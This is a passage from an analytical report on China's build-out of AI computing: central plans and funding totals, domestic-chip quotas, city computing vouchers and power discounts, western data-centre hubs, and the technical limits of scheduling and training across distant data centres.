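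The plan's text supports much of this reading, although it also shows that Beijing is interested in very large clusters and wants more capacity. The plan's likely effect is harder to judge. Ben Murphy of CSET calls it "long on aspirations and short on specifics". Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, another contributor, says that China's five-year plans have become high-level guidance that leaves room to decide later how to reach each goal.

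In April 2026 China's leadership made the computing network part of the Six Networks, a wider infrastructure programme that also covers water, power grids, telecommunications, underground pipelines and logistics. China had never before put its biggest infrastructure projects under one programme, according to The Straits Times' *Six Networks* (2026). For computing, the main change is closer planning with the power grid. The network originally had eight hubs and ten clusters, and planners have added three zones for coordinating computing and electricity.

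In September, the industry ministry followed with its own five-year plan for information and communications, which set a target of 9,800 EFLOPS of AI computing by 2030, according to Xinhua's *China releases 5-year development plan for information, communications sector* (2026). China had 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of that month, so capacity has to grow by about 37 per cent a year, compared with 146 per cent over the previous year. If the target uses 16-bit numbers, as the current count almost certainly does, it equals about 9.9 million H100s. China would then have to add about 1.7 million H100-equivalents a year, nearly twice what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The whole 2030 target is still less than half of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026.

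The industry ministry, the Cyberspace Administration and the NDRC issued the newest document, a communications roadmap, on 26 November 2026. It commits them to support clusters of more than 10,000 accelerators "in an orderly manner", according to Global Times' *China unveils 2030 roadmap for next-generation networks* (2026). It also repeats two promises from January 2025, for links of 400 and 800 gigabits per second and for a single national platform to monitor and schedule computing. Both are still plans almost two years later, which suggests that the central scheduling system is far from finished. The roadmap adds trials of links at 1.6 terabits per second and a goal of coordinating where Chinese data centres and cloud services are placed abroad.

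### Who plans and who builds

The NDRC helped issue the 2021 plan, the December 2023 opinions, the January 2025 guidelines and the November 2026 roadmap. It leads decisions on where the hubs go and speaks for the government on investment. The National Data Administration, which opened in October 2023, coordinates much of East Data, West Computing and the wider data system. The industry ministry regulates telecommunications, sets the capacity targets and runs the interconnection scheme. The cyberspace and energy authorities take part when a document covers their fields.

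These roles overlap. The data administration and the industry ministry are both responsible for connecting computing across regions, and several documents assign the same scheduling platform to a group of agencies. Computing centres also have different owners and use different kinds of chips, so a scheduler needs common rules before it can treat them as one pool. A national committee on data standards had released nine technical documents for this purpose by June 2026, according to Wang and Wu.

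Provincial governments manage construction. Each hub set up a leading group for the work, and provincial officials head those in Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and other places, according to Hanso.

State-owned telecom carriers build and operate much of the system because they already own the long-distance fibre and many data centres. China Mobile's branch in Hubei province, for example, has 27 city-level data centres and 42 computing nodes running or under construction. The branch also takes in idle capacity from other owners and rents the combined supply to customers such as AI start-ups. Private companies like Alibaba and Tencent also run large data centres, and it isn't clear how those centres would work with a state-run network.

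### How much money, and whose?

In June 2026 the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centres over five years, according to unnamed people quoted in Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*. A day later, Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) noted that officials had given the same total in January 2025. The earlier figure came from Shen Zhulin, deputy head of the National Data Administration, who expected about 400 billion yuan of direct investment a year (Fan, 2025, *National data infra design underway*).

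On 31 July 2026, NDRC spokesperson Jiang Yi gave a figure twice as large, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). The industry ministry's September plan contains yet another total.

| Amount | Source of the figure | What it covers | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion yuan over five years | National Data Administration, January 2025 | Data infrastructure, including data systems, networks and computing | Government and outside investors |
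| 2 trillion yuan over five years | Unnamed people, June 2026 | Data centres, excluding spending by private firms such as Alibaba | Mainly government bonds and state funds |
| 4 trillion yuan, 2026–30 | NDRC, July 2026 | New direct investment in computing networks | Mainly enterprises |
| 3.8 trillion yuan by 2030 | Industry ministry, September 2026 | All information infrastructure | Not stated |

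These figures overlap, so they cannot be added together. The two plans may still differ, although Trivium China is right that the 2 trillion total was old. The January 2025 figure covered computing as well as systems for cataloguing, moving and protecting data. Bloomberg's sources described a programme for data centres, with its own financing and a quota for Chinese technology. They said talks were at an early stage and details could change. The NDRC and the finance ministry did not respond to Bloomberg's questions.

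The accounts seem to disagree about who will pay. Bloomberg's sources expected most of the money to come from sovereign debt, including special government bonds with terms of more than ten years, supplemented by bank loans and private capital. But Jiang said computing relies mainly on investment by enterprises. Both could be true if the 4 trillion yuan covers both the state programme and private cloud companies' spending. "Enterprises" can also include state-owned companies such as China Mobile, so Jiang's statement doesn't mean most of the money will be private.

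Older figures show how much these totals depend on definitions. In May 2022 the NDRC said that 25 projects launched in the ten clusters since the start of the year would drive more than 190 billion yuan of investment, according to China Daily's *China plans major hike in big data investment* (2022). It expected investment in data centres and related fields to pass 3 trillion yuan between 2021 and 2025, including spending by equipment makers, telecom companies and energy suppliers. By August 2024 the official count of direct investment in the eight hubs was 43.5 billion yuan, Hanso reports. That count probably left out most company spending, since 20 leading private computing companies had put more than 200 billion yuan into Inner Mongolia alone by mid-2026, according to Xinhua.

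Bloomberg's sources said that adding power grids could raise the 2 trillion yuan figure to at least 5 trillion. China Securities, a brokerage, estimates that all six networks will cost more than 26 trillion yuan by 2030, nearly 50% more than China spent on those sectors in the previous five years.

Four trillion yuan over five years is about $118 billion a year. Trivium China puts the combined capital spending of the largest U.S. cloud companies at $760 billion in 2026, more than six times as much. The difference in what the money buys is somewhat smaller, because labour, components and construction cost less in China.

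If China spent its whole 4 trillion yuan budget on the 2030 target, it would have about 400,000 yuan for each H100-equivalent, including buildings and networks. That would have been enough in late 2025, when an H200 cost about 250,000 yuan. By October 2026 the mainland price had tripled, and the same budget would fall far short. The number of chips China can obtain may therefore matter more than the amount it plans to spend.

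### Rules that favour Chinese chips

Official support for domestic hardware predates U.S. controls on AI chips. The 2021 plan included a pledge to support large-scale use of Chinese server chips, operating systems and databases. The December 2023 goal of "safe and reliable" core technology also favors domestic suppliers, since Chinese officials often use such phrases for products that reduce dependence on foreign ones. The 15th Five-Year Plan is more direct, calling for hardware and software that China controls itself and for more government purchases of products developed in China. None of these published passages sets a minimum share for Chinese chips.

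The specific limits come from news reports citing unnamed sources. Reuters reported in November 2025 that regulators had told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide on projects further along case by case. Bloomberg's sources described a slightly less strict rule in the 2026 draft, under which local suppliers, including Huawei, should provide at least 80 per cent of technology such as AI chips. They did not say whether officials would measure that share by cost, number of chips or computing power. The measure matters because an Nvidia chip can provide much more computing power than a Chinese one.

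In May 2026, nine types of Chinese AI chip, including products from Huawei, Alibaba, Biren and Moore Threads, passed a security review by a Chinese technology-security agency, according to Bloomberg. The approvals opened the way for wider use of these chips in sectors with stricter security requirements, but they do not by themselves ban Nvidia chips or require anyone to replace them.

A quota can't raise output beyond what factories are able to make, and 赛格大道 estimates that SMIC's output already falls well short of Chinese demand. If state data centres must buy mostly Chinese chips, they will take some that private companies would otherwise have bought, and those companies will have more reason to seek Nvidia chips or rent computing abroad. Chinese chipmakers would gain reliable customers and money to expand, but in the next year or two a strict quota could leave China with less computing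 power than if state data centres bought every suitable chip they could get.

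## What do provinces and cities add?

The central government decides where the hubs go, but provinces and cities do much to attract data centres and their customers. They pay part of customers' bills, help companies build data centres, own some centres through state firms and offer cheap electricity. Some of this support puts chips to use that would otherwise be idle, but some only moves a firm or a data centre from one city to another, which adds little to the country's total computing.

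### Computing vouchers

At least 17 cities had promised computing vouchers, according to an early *Financial Times* count cited in PYMNTS's *China Offers ‘Computing Vouchers’ to Small AI Startups*. The schemes are still spreading, and Jiangxi province's rules took effect in August 2026. Firms there redeem vouchers through the province's computing exchange, which ties the subsidy to the shared network.

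Shenzhen, for example, offers vouchers to companies, universities and research institutes in the city that spend at least 500,000 yuan a year on renting computing to train large models. A voucher covers up to 50 per cent of the contract, or 60 per cent for companies less than a year old, and each applicant can receive at most 10 million yuan a year, according to Shenzhen Science and Technology Innovation Bureau's *深圳市科技创新局2025年度第二批深圳市训力券申请指南* (2025). Inference counts only when it is used to test the results of training. The city rejects projects that have already received more than half of the contract's value from other public funds.

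Suppose a two-year-old Shenzhen company rents 200 cards for 300 days at a made-up price of 10 yuan per card-hour. The bill for those 1.44 million card-hours is 14.4 million yuan. The company signs a contract with a provider on the city's approved list, applies for a voucher and receives one for 7.2 million yuan. It pays the other 7.2 million itself, or 5 yuan per card-hour. Shenzhen Science and Technology Innovation Bureau's *深圳市科技创新局2026年度第一批深圳市训力券兑现项目申请指南* (2026) lets the provider collect the voucher's value from the city only after it has delivered the service and submitted invoices, payment records and evidence of the work. The provider and the customer must have no ownership ties, which makes it harder for a group to rent chips to itself and claim the subsidy.

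If the company rented twice as many cards, the bill would be 28.8 million yuan. Half of that would exceed the cap, so the city would pay 10 million and the company 18.8 million, or about 6.5 yuan per card-hour. Once the bill passes 20 million yuan, the company pays the full 10 yuan for each additional card-hour. The scheme therefore helps small and medium-sized developers far more than it helps a company training a leading model.

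Other cities would treat the original 14.4 million yuan bill very differently, even if all of it fell within each scheme's dates:

| Place and applicant | Maximum share | Cap (yuan) | Most the scheme would pay (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen, established firm | 50% | 10 million | 7.2 million |
| Shenzhen, firm under a year old | 60% | 10 million | 8.64 million |
| Shanghai, standard city subsidy | 30% | None in the 2025 measures | 4.32 million |
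| Beijing, new-type AI research institute | 50% | 30 million | 7.2 million |
| Beijing, open-source project | 20% | 1 million | 1 million |
| Beijing, newly registered model or agent | 10% | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area | 30% | 20 million | 4.32 million |
| Wenzhou, any user | 30% for Chinese-controlled computing, 10% for other | 500,000 | 500,000 |

Beijing's 2026 voucher rules also have a tier for industrial AI projects whose computing contracts total at least 20 million yuan. It pays up to 20 per cent, capped at 5 million yuan. Support from all levels of government cannot exceed half of a contract's approved computing cost. The Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area, a district in the south-east of the city, runs its own scheme with a budget of 100 million yuan a year and counts only the GPU part of the rent, according to its *经开区2026年上半年“算力券”办事指南*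 (2026).

Shanghai is more generous to early-stage firms. Its July 2025 measures set aside 600 million yuan for computing vouchers and let the city and its districts together pay up to all of such a firm's computing rent for at most a year. By March 2026 the city was offering 1 billion yuan of vouchers a year, Huanqiu reported. In July, its measures for AI in manufacturing added support of up to 40 million yuan for renting computing to develop industrial AI.

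Shanghai's application forms show how a city can use vouchers to keep chips running. In one sample entry, a firm rents 128 Nvidia A800s for 90 days, or 11,520 card-days, and uses 10,190 of them, about 88 per cent. Officials use such lists to check and calculate the subsidy, and applicants must be able to match every job to a computer log, according to Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026). Other sample entries list the A100, the H100 and Huawei's Ascend 910B. The entries are only illustrations, but they suggest that Shanghai will subsidise work on stockpiled U.S. chips as well as Chinese ones.

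Shenzhen's guide has no bonus for Chinese chips either. The city of Beijing refuses to subsidise equipment that national authorities have called a security risk or advised against using. The rule names no products, but it could exclude some Nvidia chips because central authorities banned certain models in September 2025, according to Semafor's *China slashes big data centers’ electric bills* (2025).

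Wenzhou, a manufacturing city in Zhejiang province, explicitly favours Chinese chips in its computing subsidies. Its districts generally pay up to 30 per cent of the bill for Chinese-controlled computing and 10 per cent for anything else, under Wenzhou Municipal Government's *温州市加快人工智能创新发展的若干政策举措（2025—2027年）* (2025). At those rates, a customer pays 70 yuan of every 100 spent on Chinese chips and 90 on foreign ones, so the Chinese service can charge about 29 per cent more before it costs the customer more. But nobody can receive more than 500,000 yuan a year, so customers with annual bills above 5 million yuan get the same subsidy whichever chips they use.

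A computing voucher adds useful computation only if it pays for time on chips that would otherwise be idle. If customers are already queuing for the advanced chips it is spent on, the voucher mostly changes who gets to use them, and the provider may keep part of the subsidy by charging more.

Competition between cities also pushes the rates up. Under its 2025 rules, Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, paid 30 per cent of a firm's computing bill, up to 6 million yuan. A revised draft would raise the rate to 50 per cent and the cap to 20 million yuan, and drop the minimum bill of 500,000 yuan. The district would still cut every payment in proportion if claims exceeded its budget, so an applicant can't be sure of the full rate.

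### Construction aid and locally owned centres

Support for construction usually covers a smaller share of the cost. Shanghai offers up to 10 per cent for facilities built on Chinese-controlled technology. A draft from Shanghai's Pudong district proposed covering 2 to 4 per cent of the cost of buying or renting servers, for owners who installed at least 1,000 cards in 2024 or 2025 and let the authorities schedule them. The scheduling requirement would do more than the subsidy to stretch the supply of chips, because it would bring privately owned cards into a shared pool.

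Hangzhou's 2024 AI measures subsidise loans for approved projects worth at least 50 million yuan. The subsidy covers up to 1.5 percentage points of interest, capped at half of the interest and 10 million yuan a year per company. A developer who borrows 500 million yuan could save up to 7.5 million yuan a year.

Local governments also contribute land. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) reports that Shatian, a small town in the southern city of Dongguan, is to get a 9,000-acre data and computing park on a barren island by 2030, at a cost of 100 billion yuan ($14.7 billion). Jiashan, a county next to Shanghai, has opened the first phase of a 5-billion-yuan centre with 15 EFLOPS, equivalent to about 15,000 H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic. Both places have space near large cities where land is scarce.

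Many local governments also own computing capacity through state companies. In Longgang, the district's urban investment company and two government departments share responsibility for building up a local computing pool under the district's AI measures. They plan to rent some capacity, build some nearby and match it to users. Chinese local governments use urban investment companies to borrow and build, usually for roads, housing and utilities.

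The central government has tried to slow this down by setting conditions for computing centres built by local governments and state firms. Reporters from *Outlook Weekly*, a magazine of the state news agency Xinhua, found in spring 2026 that some places got around the conditions. In some cases a private company leads the project and helps attract investors. In others a state company buys servers without building a centre. The head of a state company in eastern China said buying servers this way put less strain on cash flow and left the company owning the GPUs.

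The state companies can end up paying for the discounts. The head of one told the magazine that its city wanted cheap computing to attract businesses, but private operators refused to provide it, so the state company did. The city subsidised the customers but not the centre, and the company could cover its running costs but not the depreciation of its equipment. The city's support for AI firms was therefore larger than its voucher budget showed.

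### Cheaper electricity for Chinese chips

In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to 50 per cent for large data centres that ran on Chinese chips. Data centres using foreign chips did not qualify, according to the version in *Il Sole 24 Ore*. Technology companies had complained to regulators that domestic chips raised their costs after the central government banned purchases of some Nvidia models.

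The reports treat Huawei's and Cambricon's products as Chinese, although many of Huawei's Ascend chips contain logic dies from Taiwan and memory from South Korea. It is less clear how local officials would handle a data centre with both Chinese and foreign chips. Many centres have both, so how officials handle them would affect how much the discount changes what they buy.

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese provinces offer steep power discounts to AI companies using China-made chips* notes that the size of the discount and the condition on chips come from people "familiar with the matter". Inner Mongolia's official 2024 opinions on green computing support only the more general claim that data centres get cheap power. They promise stable, low-cost electricity, at least 80 per cent of it from green sources, and encourage AI centres to sign multi-year contracts directly with wind and solar producers.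 Centres that cost more than 10 billion yuan and have more than 10 EFLOPS can also get an allocation of renewable generation. The electricity section mentions neither a 50 per cent discount nor the origin of the chips. The opinions date from the year before the newspaper's report, so the province may have added the chip condition later.

Industry experts said Chinese chips used 30 to 50 per cent more power than Nvidia's H20, according to TechChannel News' *China cuts data centre energy costs to rev up homegrown chip adoption*. If that is the difference for the same amount of work, a discount of 23 to 33 per cent would equalise the electricity bills. The full 50 per cent discount would make the bill for Chinese chips 25 to 35 per cent lower than the H20's. Companies would then save on electricity by choosing the less efficient chips, and the local government or the power supplier would bear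 the cost of the extra electricity.

A power discount makes it cheaper for a company to run the Chinese chips it already owns, and might lead it to use older ones for longer. But the discount cannot get the company more Chinese chips while factories are short of memory and manufacturing capacity.

### Ulanqab and Guizhou

Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia within a few hundred kilometres of Beijing, is the most striking recent success. Its operating and planned data centres came to about 12.5 gigawatts in June 2026, compared with about 1.2 gigawatts online in 2025, according to Goldman Sachs figures cited by 赛格大道. The two figures are not directly comparable because the newer one includes unbuilt centres, although the article describes the difference as more than tenfold growth. The bank's analysts call Ulanqab one of the largest and fastest-growing AI computing clusters in the Asia-Pacific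 region.

The city offers cheap power, proximity to Beijing and strong government support. Its Jining data park also belongs to the Horinger cluster, one of the ten in the national programme. Inner Mongolia directs new data centres of 3,000 racks or more to that cluster and does not support large projects elsewhere in the region.

Guizhou, a mountainous province in the south-west, adopted a "big data" strategy in 2014, eight years before East Data, West Computing began. It used its cool climate and cheap power to attract data centres. Apple keeps its Chinese iCloud service there through a local partner, and Huawei and Tencent have large sites. Dozens of data centres have opened in recent years, according to Tom's Hardware's *China shifting massive AI data center complexes to rural provinces*.

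Guizhou is more than 800 kilometres from Shenzhen, the nearest of the big technology centres, but the distance adds little delay. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so data takes at least 4 milliseconds each way, and somewhat more on real routes. That is well within the 20 milliseconds the central government allows between a cluster and its users. Ulanqab's location helps with repairs at least as much as with data transmission, because engineers from Beijing can reach a faulty cluster in a few hours.

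Guizhou and Ulanqab developed to serve different customers. Guizhou built its industry on cloud storage and services, which suited the less urgent work that the national programme first assigned to the west. A building designed for storage may not suit AI, because racks of accelerators need far more power and cooling. Ulanqab is doing most of its building now, when customers already know they want large AI clusters. 赛格大道 lists DeepSeek, ByteDance, Huawei, Alibaba, Apple and Tencent as customers of Ulanqab and two other western cities, Qingyang and Zhongwei, but doesn't specify which cities each company uses.

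They differ more in how they are financed. Private companies have invested heavily in Inner Mongolia. When a company like ByteDance fills a data centre with its own servers, it has already identified demand for them, and it bears most of the loss if it misjudged that demand. The local government still risks money on roads, substations and cheap power.

Guizhou also has large private tenants, but its government is much less able to support new projects because it is one of China's most indebted provinces. In December 2022 a state-owned builder in Zunyi, the province's second-largest city, extended about 15.6 billion yuan of bank loans to 20 years because it could not repay them on time. The company built roads and other city infrastructure, so its troubles don't show that data centres lose money. *Outlook Weekly* found that places with healthier finances issue most of the computing vouchers,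 and a province struggling with old loans can't easily match Shenzhen's subsidies or cover a local centre's losses for years. Electricity discounts may appeal to it more because they don't all have to come from the budget at once.

### Why so many places build at once

赛格大道 blames the way officials are judged. The central government wants China to control its own computing technology, which is hard for a mayor to demonstrate. A data centre is easy to show to superiors because it has an investment total, a number of racks, a capacity in petaflops and an opening ceremony. Customers care about the price of a card-hour, the stability of the cluster and the cost of producing a million tokens, and an official can meet every construction target without learning whether the centre would satisfy customers on any of these.

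The same pattern appears in other industries. A research institute at the business news outlet Yicai counted the sectors named in cities' new five-year plans. AI appeared in 119 plans, and the "low-altitude economy" of drones and small aircraft appeared in 257. More than 90 of China's 293 prefecture-level cities chose almost all of the 20 most popular sectors. Computing centres had already spread to small places by 2024, when authorities and companies put 458 related projects out to tender. Dong'e county in Shandong planned a centre costing 1.5 billion yuan.

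Some local targets cover customers as well as capacity. Chongqing's June 2026 plan aims for 100 EFLOPS of AI computing that the city can schedule by 2027, along with 100 combined uses of AI and more than 10,000 companies using computing. Some of the capacity will be in Xinjiang, where Chongqing is helping to build a base of its own. Counting user companies is better than counting racks, but it gives little idea of how many hours the chips run.

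Rivalry between cities also leads some local governments to spend on computing that they may not need. Local officials in the Yangtze River Delta told *Outlook Weekly* that they knew they should build according to local needs, but worried about missing an opportunity or falling behind nearby cities. One manufacturing city with little demand for AI computing copied its neighbours' voucher schemes and could not give all the vouchers away. Another place built a large computing centre although local demand would fill less than a third of it.

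Subsidising computing can still make sense for a single city, because a start-up may leave if a neighbouring city pays half of its computing bill and its own city pays nothing. A software company in Jiangsu province set up a joint venture in Shanghai, attracted by the subsidies and by the city's help in finding a computing partner. But when every city matches the offer, firms have little reason to move and all the cities pay more. Some firms open a local branch mainly to collect subsidies, and if a subsidised AI company fails, it leaves few assets for the government to recover.

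Other things may matter more to companies than the subsidies. A Suzhou maker of chip-design software moved its headquarters to Shanghai in early 2026, and its deputy general manager, Yao Feng, said the local industry and the chance to test products with customers mattered more than computing policy. Several other companies told the magazine much the same. Officials and executives it interviewed suggested that cities should spend less on computing and more on finding real uses for AI.

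### The case for building early

Demand is growing fast enough to fill some projects that look excessive today. Models in China processed more than 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, up from 100 trillion at the end of 2025 and 100 billion at the start of 2024. If demand for a centre that is one-third full grew by 40 per cent every three months, as the national total did in early 2026, the centre would fill in about ten months. That growth rate is optimistic for a small city, because new customers might prefer a better cluster elsewhere.

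Local governments also expect computing to bring other industries with it. Jiujiang, a city in Jiangxi province, subsidises both computing and electricity, and has put 1.085 billion yuan from a 2-billion-yuan fund into projects mainly for power and computing. Zhang and Xu (2026) describe the city's hope that reliable power will attract computing, computing will attract industry, and industry will support further investment in power. Their article reads like promotion and reports no returns yet. Chinese cities followed similar reasoning when they built industrial parks before finding tenants.

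Poor areas have a further reason to host data centres. Tom's Hardware reports that residents near Guizhou's data centres have praised the new roads and said that villagers can now find work close to home, but it also notes that China tightly controls objections and protests. A data centre that makes little money might still be worthwhile for a county if it pays for infrastructure that other businesses can use. That benefit should be compared with what the county would have gained by spending the same money directly on roads.

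The argument for building early is strongest for infrastructure that takes a long time to build and lasts a long time. In its opinions, Inner Mongolia tells planners to reserve sites for wind and solar farms and to build the grid somewhat ahead of demand. A substation or an empty data hall can sit unused for two years and lose little value, and having one ready lets a company install chips quickly once it obtains them. Accelerators age much faster and are in short supply, so a city that buys them before it has customers may keep them from others who could have used them immediately.

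## Can distant data centres work as one?

An idle chip in Gansu can help a company in Shanghai only if the company can find it, send work to it and pay its owner. The national computing network is supposed to make this easy. People use that phrase for three different systems. A marketplace lists spare capacity for customers to choose from. A scheduler takes a customer's job and picks a data centre to run it. The most ambitious system splits one job across several data centres, so they work almost as a single machine.

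Officials often compare the network to a power grid, but computing power can't travel down a line. The network carries data and tasks to the chips, as People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026) explains. The three systems do this differently:

| Step | Marketplace | Scheduler | Split job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Owner lists chips and prices | Owner connects its control software to the platform | As for a scheduler, with fast links between sites |
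| Monitoring | Owner updates the listing | Platform reads how many chips are free | Platform also tracks the speed and delay of each link |
| Dispatch | Customer picks a data centre | Software picks a data centre | Software divides the job and starts all parts together |
| Data transfer | Customer uploads data | Platform copies data to the chosen site | Sites also exchange results throughout the job |
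| Billing | Customer pays the seller | Platform meters the job | Platform divides the bill among the owners |

### The marketplace

Most existing platforms are marketplaces, according to *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from Purple Mountain Laboratories, a network research institute in Nanjing. They publish specifications and prices and match buyers with sellers, but they can't schedule work. For the largest training jobs, the buyer and seller sign a contract offline, engineers set up the cluster by hand, and the platform does little more than record the order.

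The national computing service platform is the biggest effort of this type. Xinhua reported that by September 2026 the platform's marketplace had more than 10,000 enterprise users, over 200 service providers and more than 2,000 computing products, and offered access to more than 300 large models. The platform was also connecting the platforms of 31 provincial-level regions. These figures don't measure how much computing customers bought, because the user count could include companies that registered once and never returned, and the product count could include products that never sold.

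The counts of regional interconnection nodes and transmission corridors do not show whether the network is putting idle chips to work. Figures for the jobs that have moved and the card-hours that customers in one region have bought from another would show this, but official reports on the network do not include them.

### Sending a whole job to one site

A scheduler needs much more access to a data centre than a marketplace does. In the design that Zhou and colleagues describe, a gateway first connects the centre's internal network to long-distance lines. The centre's software then gives the platform standard functions for managing accounts, monitoring chips, starting jobs and metering use. The platform counts free chips server by server, because 80 free chips spread across 80 servers are little use to a job that needs ten servers with all eight chips free.

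When a job arrives, the scheduler works out what chips, storage and network capacity the job needs. It discards sites without enough suitable chips, then those without enough storage, then those with slow connections. The platform copies the training data and any saved model to the site that remains, starts the job and records the chip time for billing.

China has made the most progress on monitoring. In spring 2026, the monitoring system at Pengcheng Laboratory covered 1,370 EFLOPS, equal to roughly 1.4 million H100s. Feng reports in *China's national computing power network accepts first provinces* that an earlier network, C2NET, pooled just over 3 EFLOPS when it admitted its first provinces.

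Officials can monitor most of China's AI computing, but probably can't send work to much of it. CGTN (2026) describes the 1,370 EFLOPS as "connected" to a monitoring and dispatch platform, but the laboratory's own staff told People's Daily that the capacity was in the monitoring system, which they called the eyes of the network. In June 2026 the same laboratory was still developing the control centre that would schedule large jobs, according to Xinwen Lianbo's *A Rapidly Expanding Computing Network Set to Create Millions of Jobs* (2026).

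The National Supercomputing Internet, a separate network for research and industry, is further along. Its core node in Zhengzhou, in central China, began trial operation on 5 February 2026 with more than 30,000 Chinese-made accelerators and had 60,000 by 14 April, according to Xinhua's *China activates its largest scientific intelligent computing cluster* (2026). Users describe what they need in ordinary language. An AI agent then breaks the request into tasks, chooses models and assigns computing resources.

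The Zhengzhou cluster has run large scientific simulations, including one of 41.47 billion atoms and one of the human brain's 86 billion neurons, according to the South China Morning Post's *China doubles ‘AI for science’ computing scale in two months* (2026). Real jobs like these are better evidence than a count of connected sites. But they show what 60,000 chips in one place can do, and a researcher could get the same results from Zhengzhou without a national scheduler.

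### How much does distance matter?

Light takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 2,000 kilometres through optical fibre, so a round trip to a data centre that far away takes about 20 milliseconds. This delay is small enough for most inference. A chatbot takes seconds to write a reply, and the delay occurs only once per reply because the data centre streams the tokens continuously.

The size of the data often matters more than the distance it travels. At a hospital in Jingzhou, Hubei province, a radiologist uploads CT images and receives a preliminary assessment in less than ten seconds, People's Daily reports. If a scan were 500 megabytes and the hospital's connection ran at one gigabit per second, the upload would take four seconds, 200 times as long as a signal takes to reach a data centre 2,000 kilometres away and return.

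Some work needs chips nearby, and remote surgery is the usual example. An AI agent that calls a model 500 times in a row would also lose 10 seconds if each call added a 20-millisecond round trip, although that may not matter if the whole task takes an hour. Splitting the decode stage of inference between distant sites makes little sense, however, because each token would have to cross the link and return before the model could start the next one. With the same 20-millisecond round trip, a user could never receive more than 50 tokens a second.

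Training data can travel a long way too. The 15 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 3 would occupy about 60 terabytes at four bytes a token. A 100-gigabit-per-second link could carry them in 80 minutes, while a one-gigabit link would take more than five days. *Development of Data and Computing Convergent Network* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qingyang, the computing hub in Gansu, has 100-gigabit channels to ten eastern cities. Those channels are fast enough to deliver the data for a training run that stays in Qingyang.

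Long links often run far below their rated speed. Data centres usually move data with remote direct memory access (RDMA), which copies it straight from one machine's memory to another's. RDMA works best when a receiver can quickly signal a sender to slow down. Over 1,000 kilometres that signal takes 5 milliseconds, and a 100-gigabit-per-second link delivers another 60 megabytes before it arrives. Liu and colleagues report that throughput between Nanjing and Beijing rose from 25 to 96 gigabits per second in a test where gateways controlled congestion separately at each end.

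Network capacity is another limit. Xinwen Lianbo reported in June that the fibre between east and west can barely keep up with the growth in computing. China Telecom is laying a new cable beside the high-speed railway from Xi'an to Chongqing, with 16 times the capacity of the previous generation of cable.

### Splitting one training job

Training is much harder to divide. In the most common arrangement, each site holds a full copy of the model and trains it on different data. After every step, the sites combine their updates so that the copies stay identical. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the updates total 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A link of 400 gigabits per second carries 50 gigabytes a second, so each exchange takes 4 seconds, far longer than the 10 milliseconds light needs to travel between the sites.

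If the chips compute for 16 seconds in each step and then wait 4 seconds for the exchange, they work 80 per cent of the time. On a link of 10 gigabits per second, the exchange would take 160 seconds and the chips would work only 9 per cent of the time. Engineers can shorten the wait by sending the first updates while the chips are still calculating the rest, but this can save at most 16 of the 160 seconds.

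The main remedy is for the sites to exchange updates less often. If they exchange them every 64 steps, each exchange takes 4 seconds over the fast link for every 1,024 seconds of computing, or 0.4 per cent of the time. Exchanges over the slow link still take about 14 per cent, but this falls to 2 per cent if they happen every 500 steps.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Di-PS*, explain the standard method, called DiLoCo. Every cluster starts from the same parameters, θ, and trains alone for a set number of steps. Cluster i ends with its own parameters, θᵢ. A second calculation then updates the shared model:

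new θ = θ − γ × average of (θ − θᵢ) over all clusters

The constant γ sets how far the shared model moves. If γ is 1, the new model is the average of the clusters' models. For example, a parameter that starts at 2.0 and ends at 1.6 in one cluster and 1.8 in another becomes 1.7. Each cluster then receives the new model and starts the next round.

The drawback is that the clusters' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, because each cluster trains without the others' latest progress. Differences in speed make this worse. Fast clusters waste time if they wait for slow ones, but if they don't wait, the slow clusters send updates calculated from an outdated model. Li and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on four simulated clusters of different speeds and found that plain DiLoCo without waiting failed to converge, meaning that the model did not settle into a good solution.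 The problem grew as the differences in speed increased.

The system adds a central server that keeps a history of updates and gives less influence to unusual ones. It trained a model with 100 billion parameters on more than 10,000 accelerators in up to nine clusters. Coordinating the clusters took less than 6 per cent of the training time. The system also had to cope with unreliable hardware, as one newly built cluster failed 31 times in 33 days.

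This run is the strongest evidence that China can train a large model across separate clusters, because it was long and used thousands of chips. The 6 per cent measures only time, though, so it would not include any loss in how much the model learned from each step. In smaller tests, models learned about as well with this system as with methods that make every cluster wait for the others.

Other Chinese tests covered known distances. *Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training* (Lei, Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a 3 per cent loss of performance when using 1,024 GPUs in two data centres 120 kilometres apart. Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes Pilot Commercial Deployment of LLM Distributed Training* reports that China Telecom used the same number of GPUs to train a 177-billion-parameter model over 500 kilometres of installed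 fibre.

Training across distant data centres isn't unique to China. NVIDIA promotes it to customers whose sites lack the power, cooling or space for a larger cluster. China has the additional problem that its best chips are scarce and already spread among many owners.

### Where does the 98 per cent figure come from?

The best-known Chinese claim about distant data centres concerns the Future Network Test Facility, a research network with more than 55,000 kilometres of fibre in 40 cities. Liu Yunjie, the facility's director, said that computing pooled over 2,000 kilometres could reach 98 per cent of the efficiency of a single data centre of the same size, according to Science and Technology Daily's *我国信息通信领域首个国家重大科技基础设施投运* (2025). China's cabinet put the facility on a list of major science projects in 2013, according to 河套网's *Future Network Testing Facility Project* (2021), and it passed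 its final national review on 3 December 2025.

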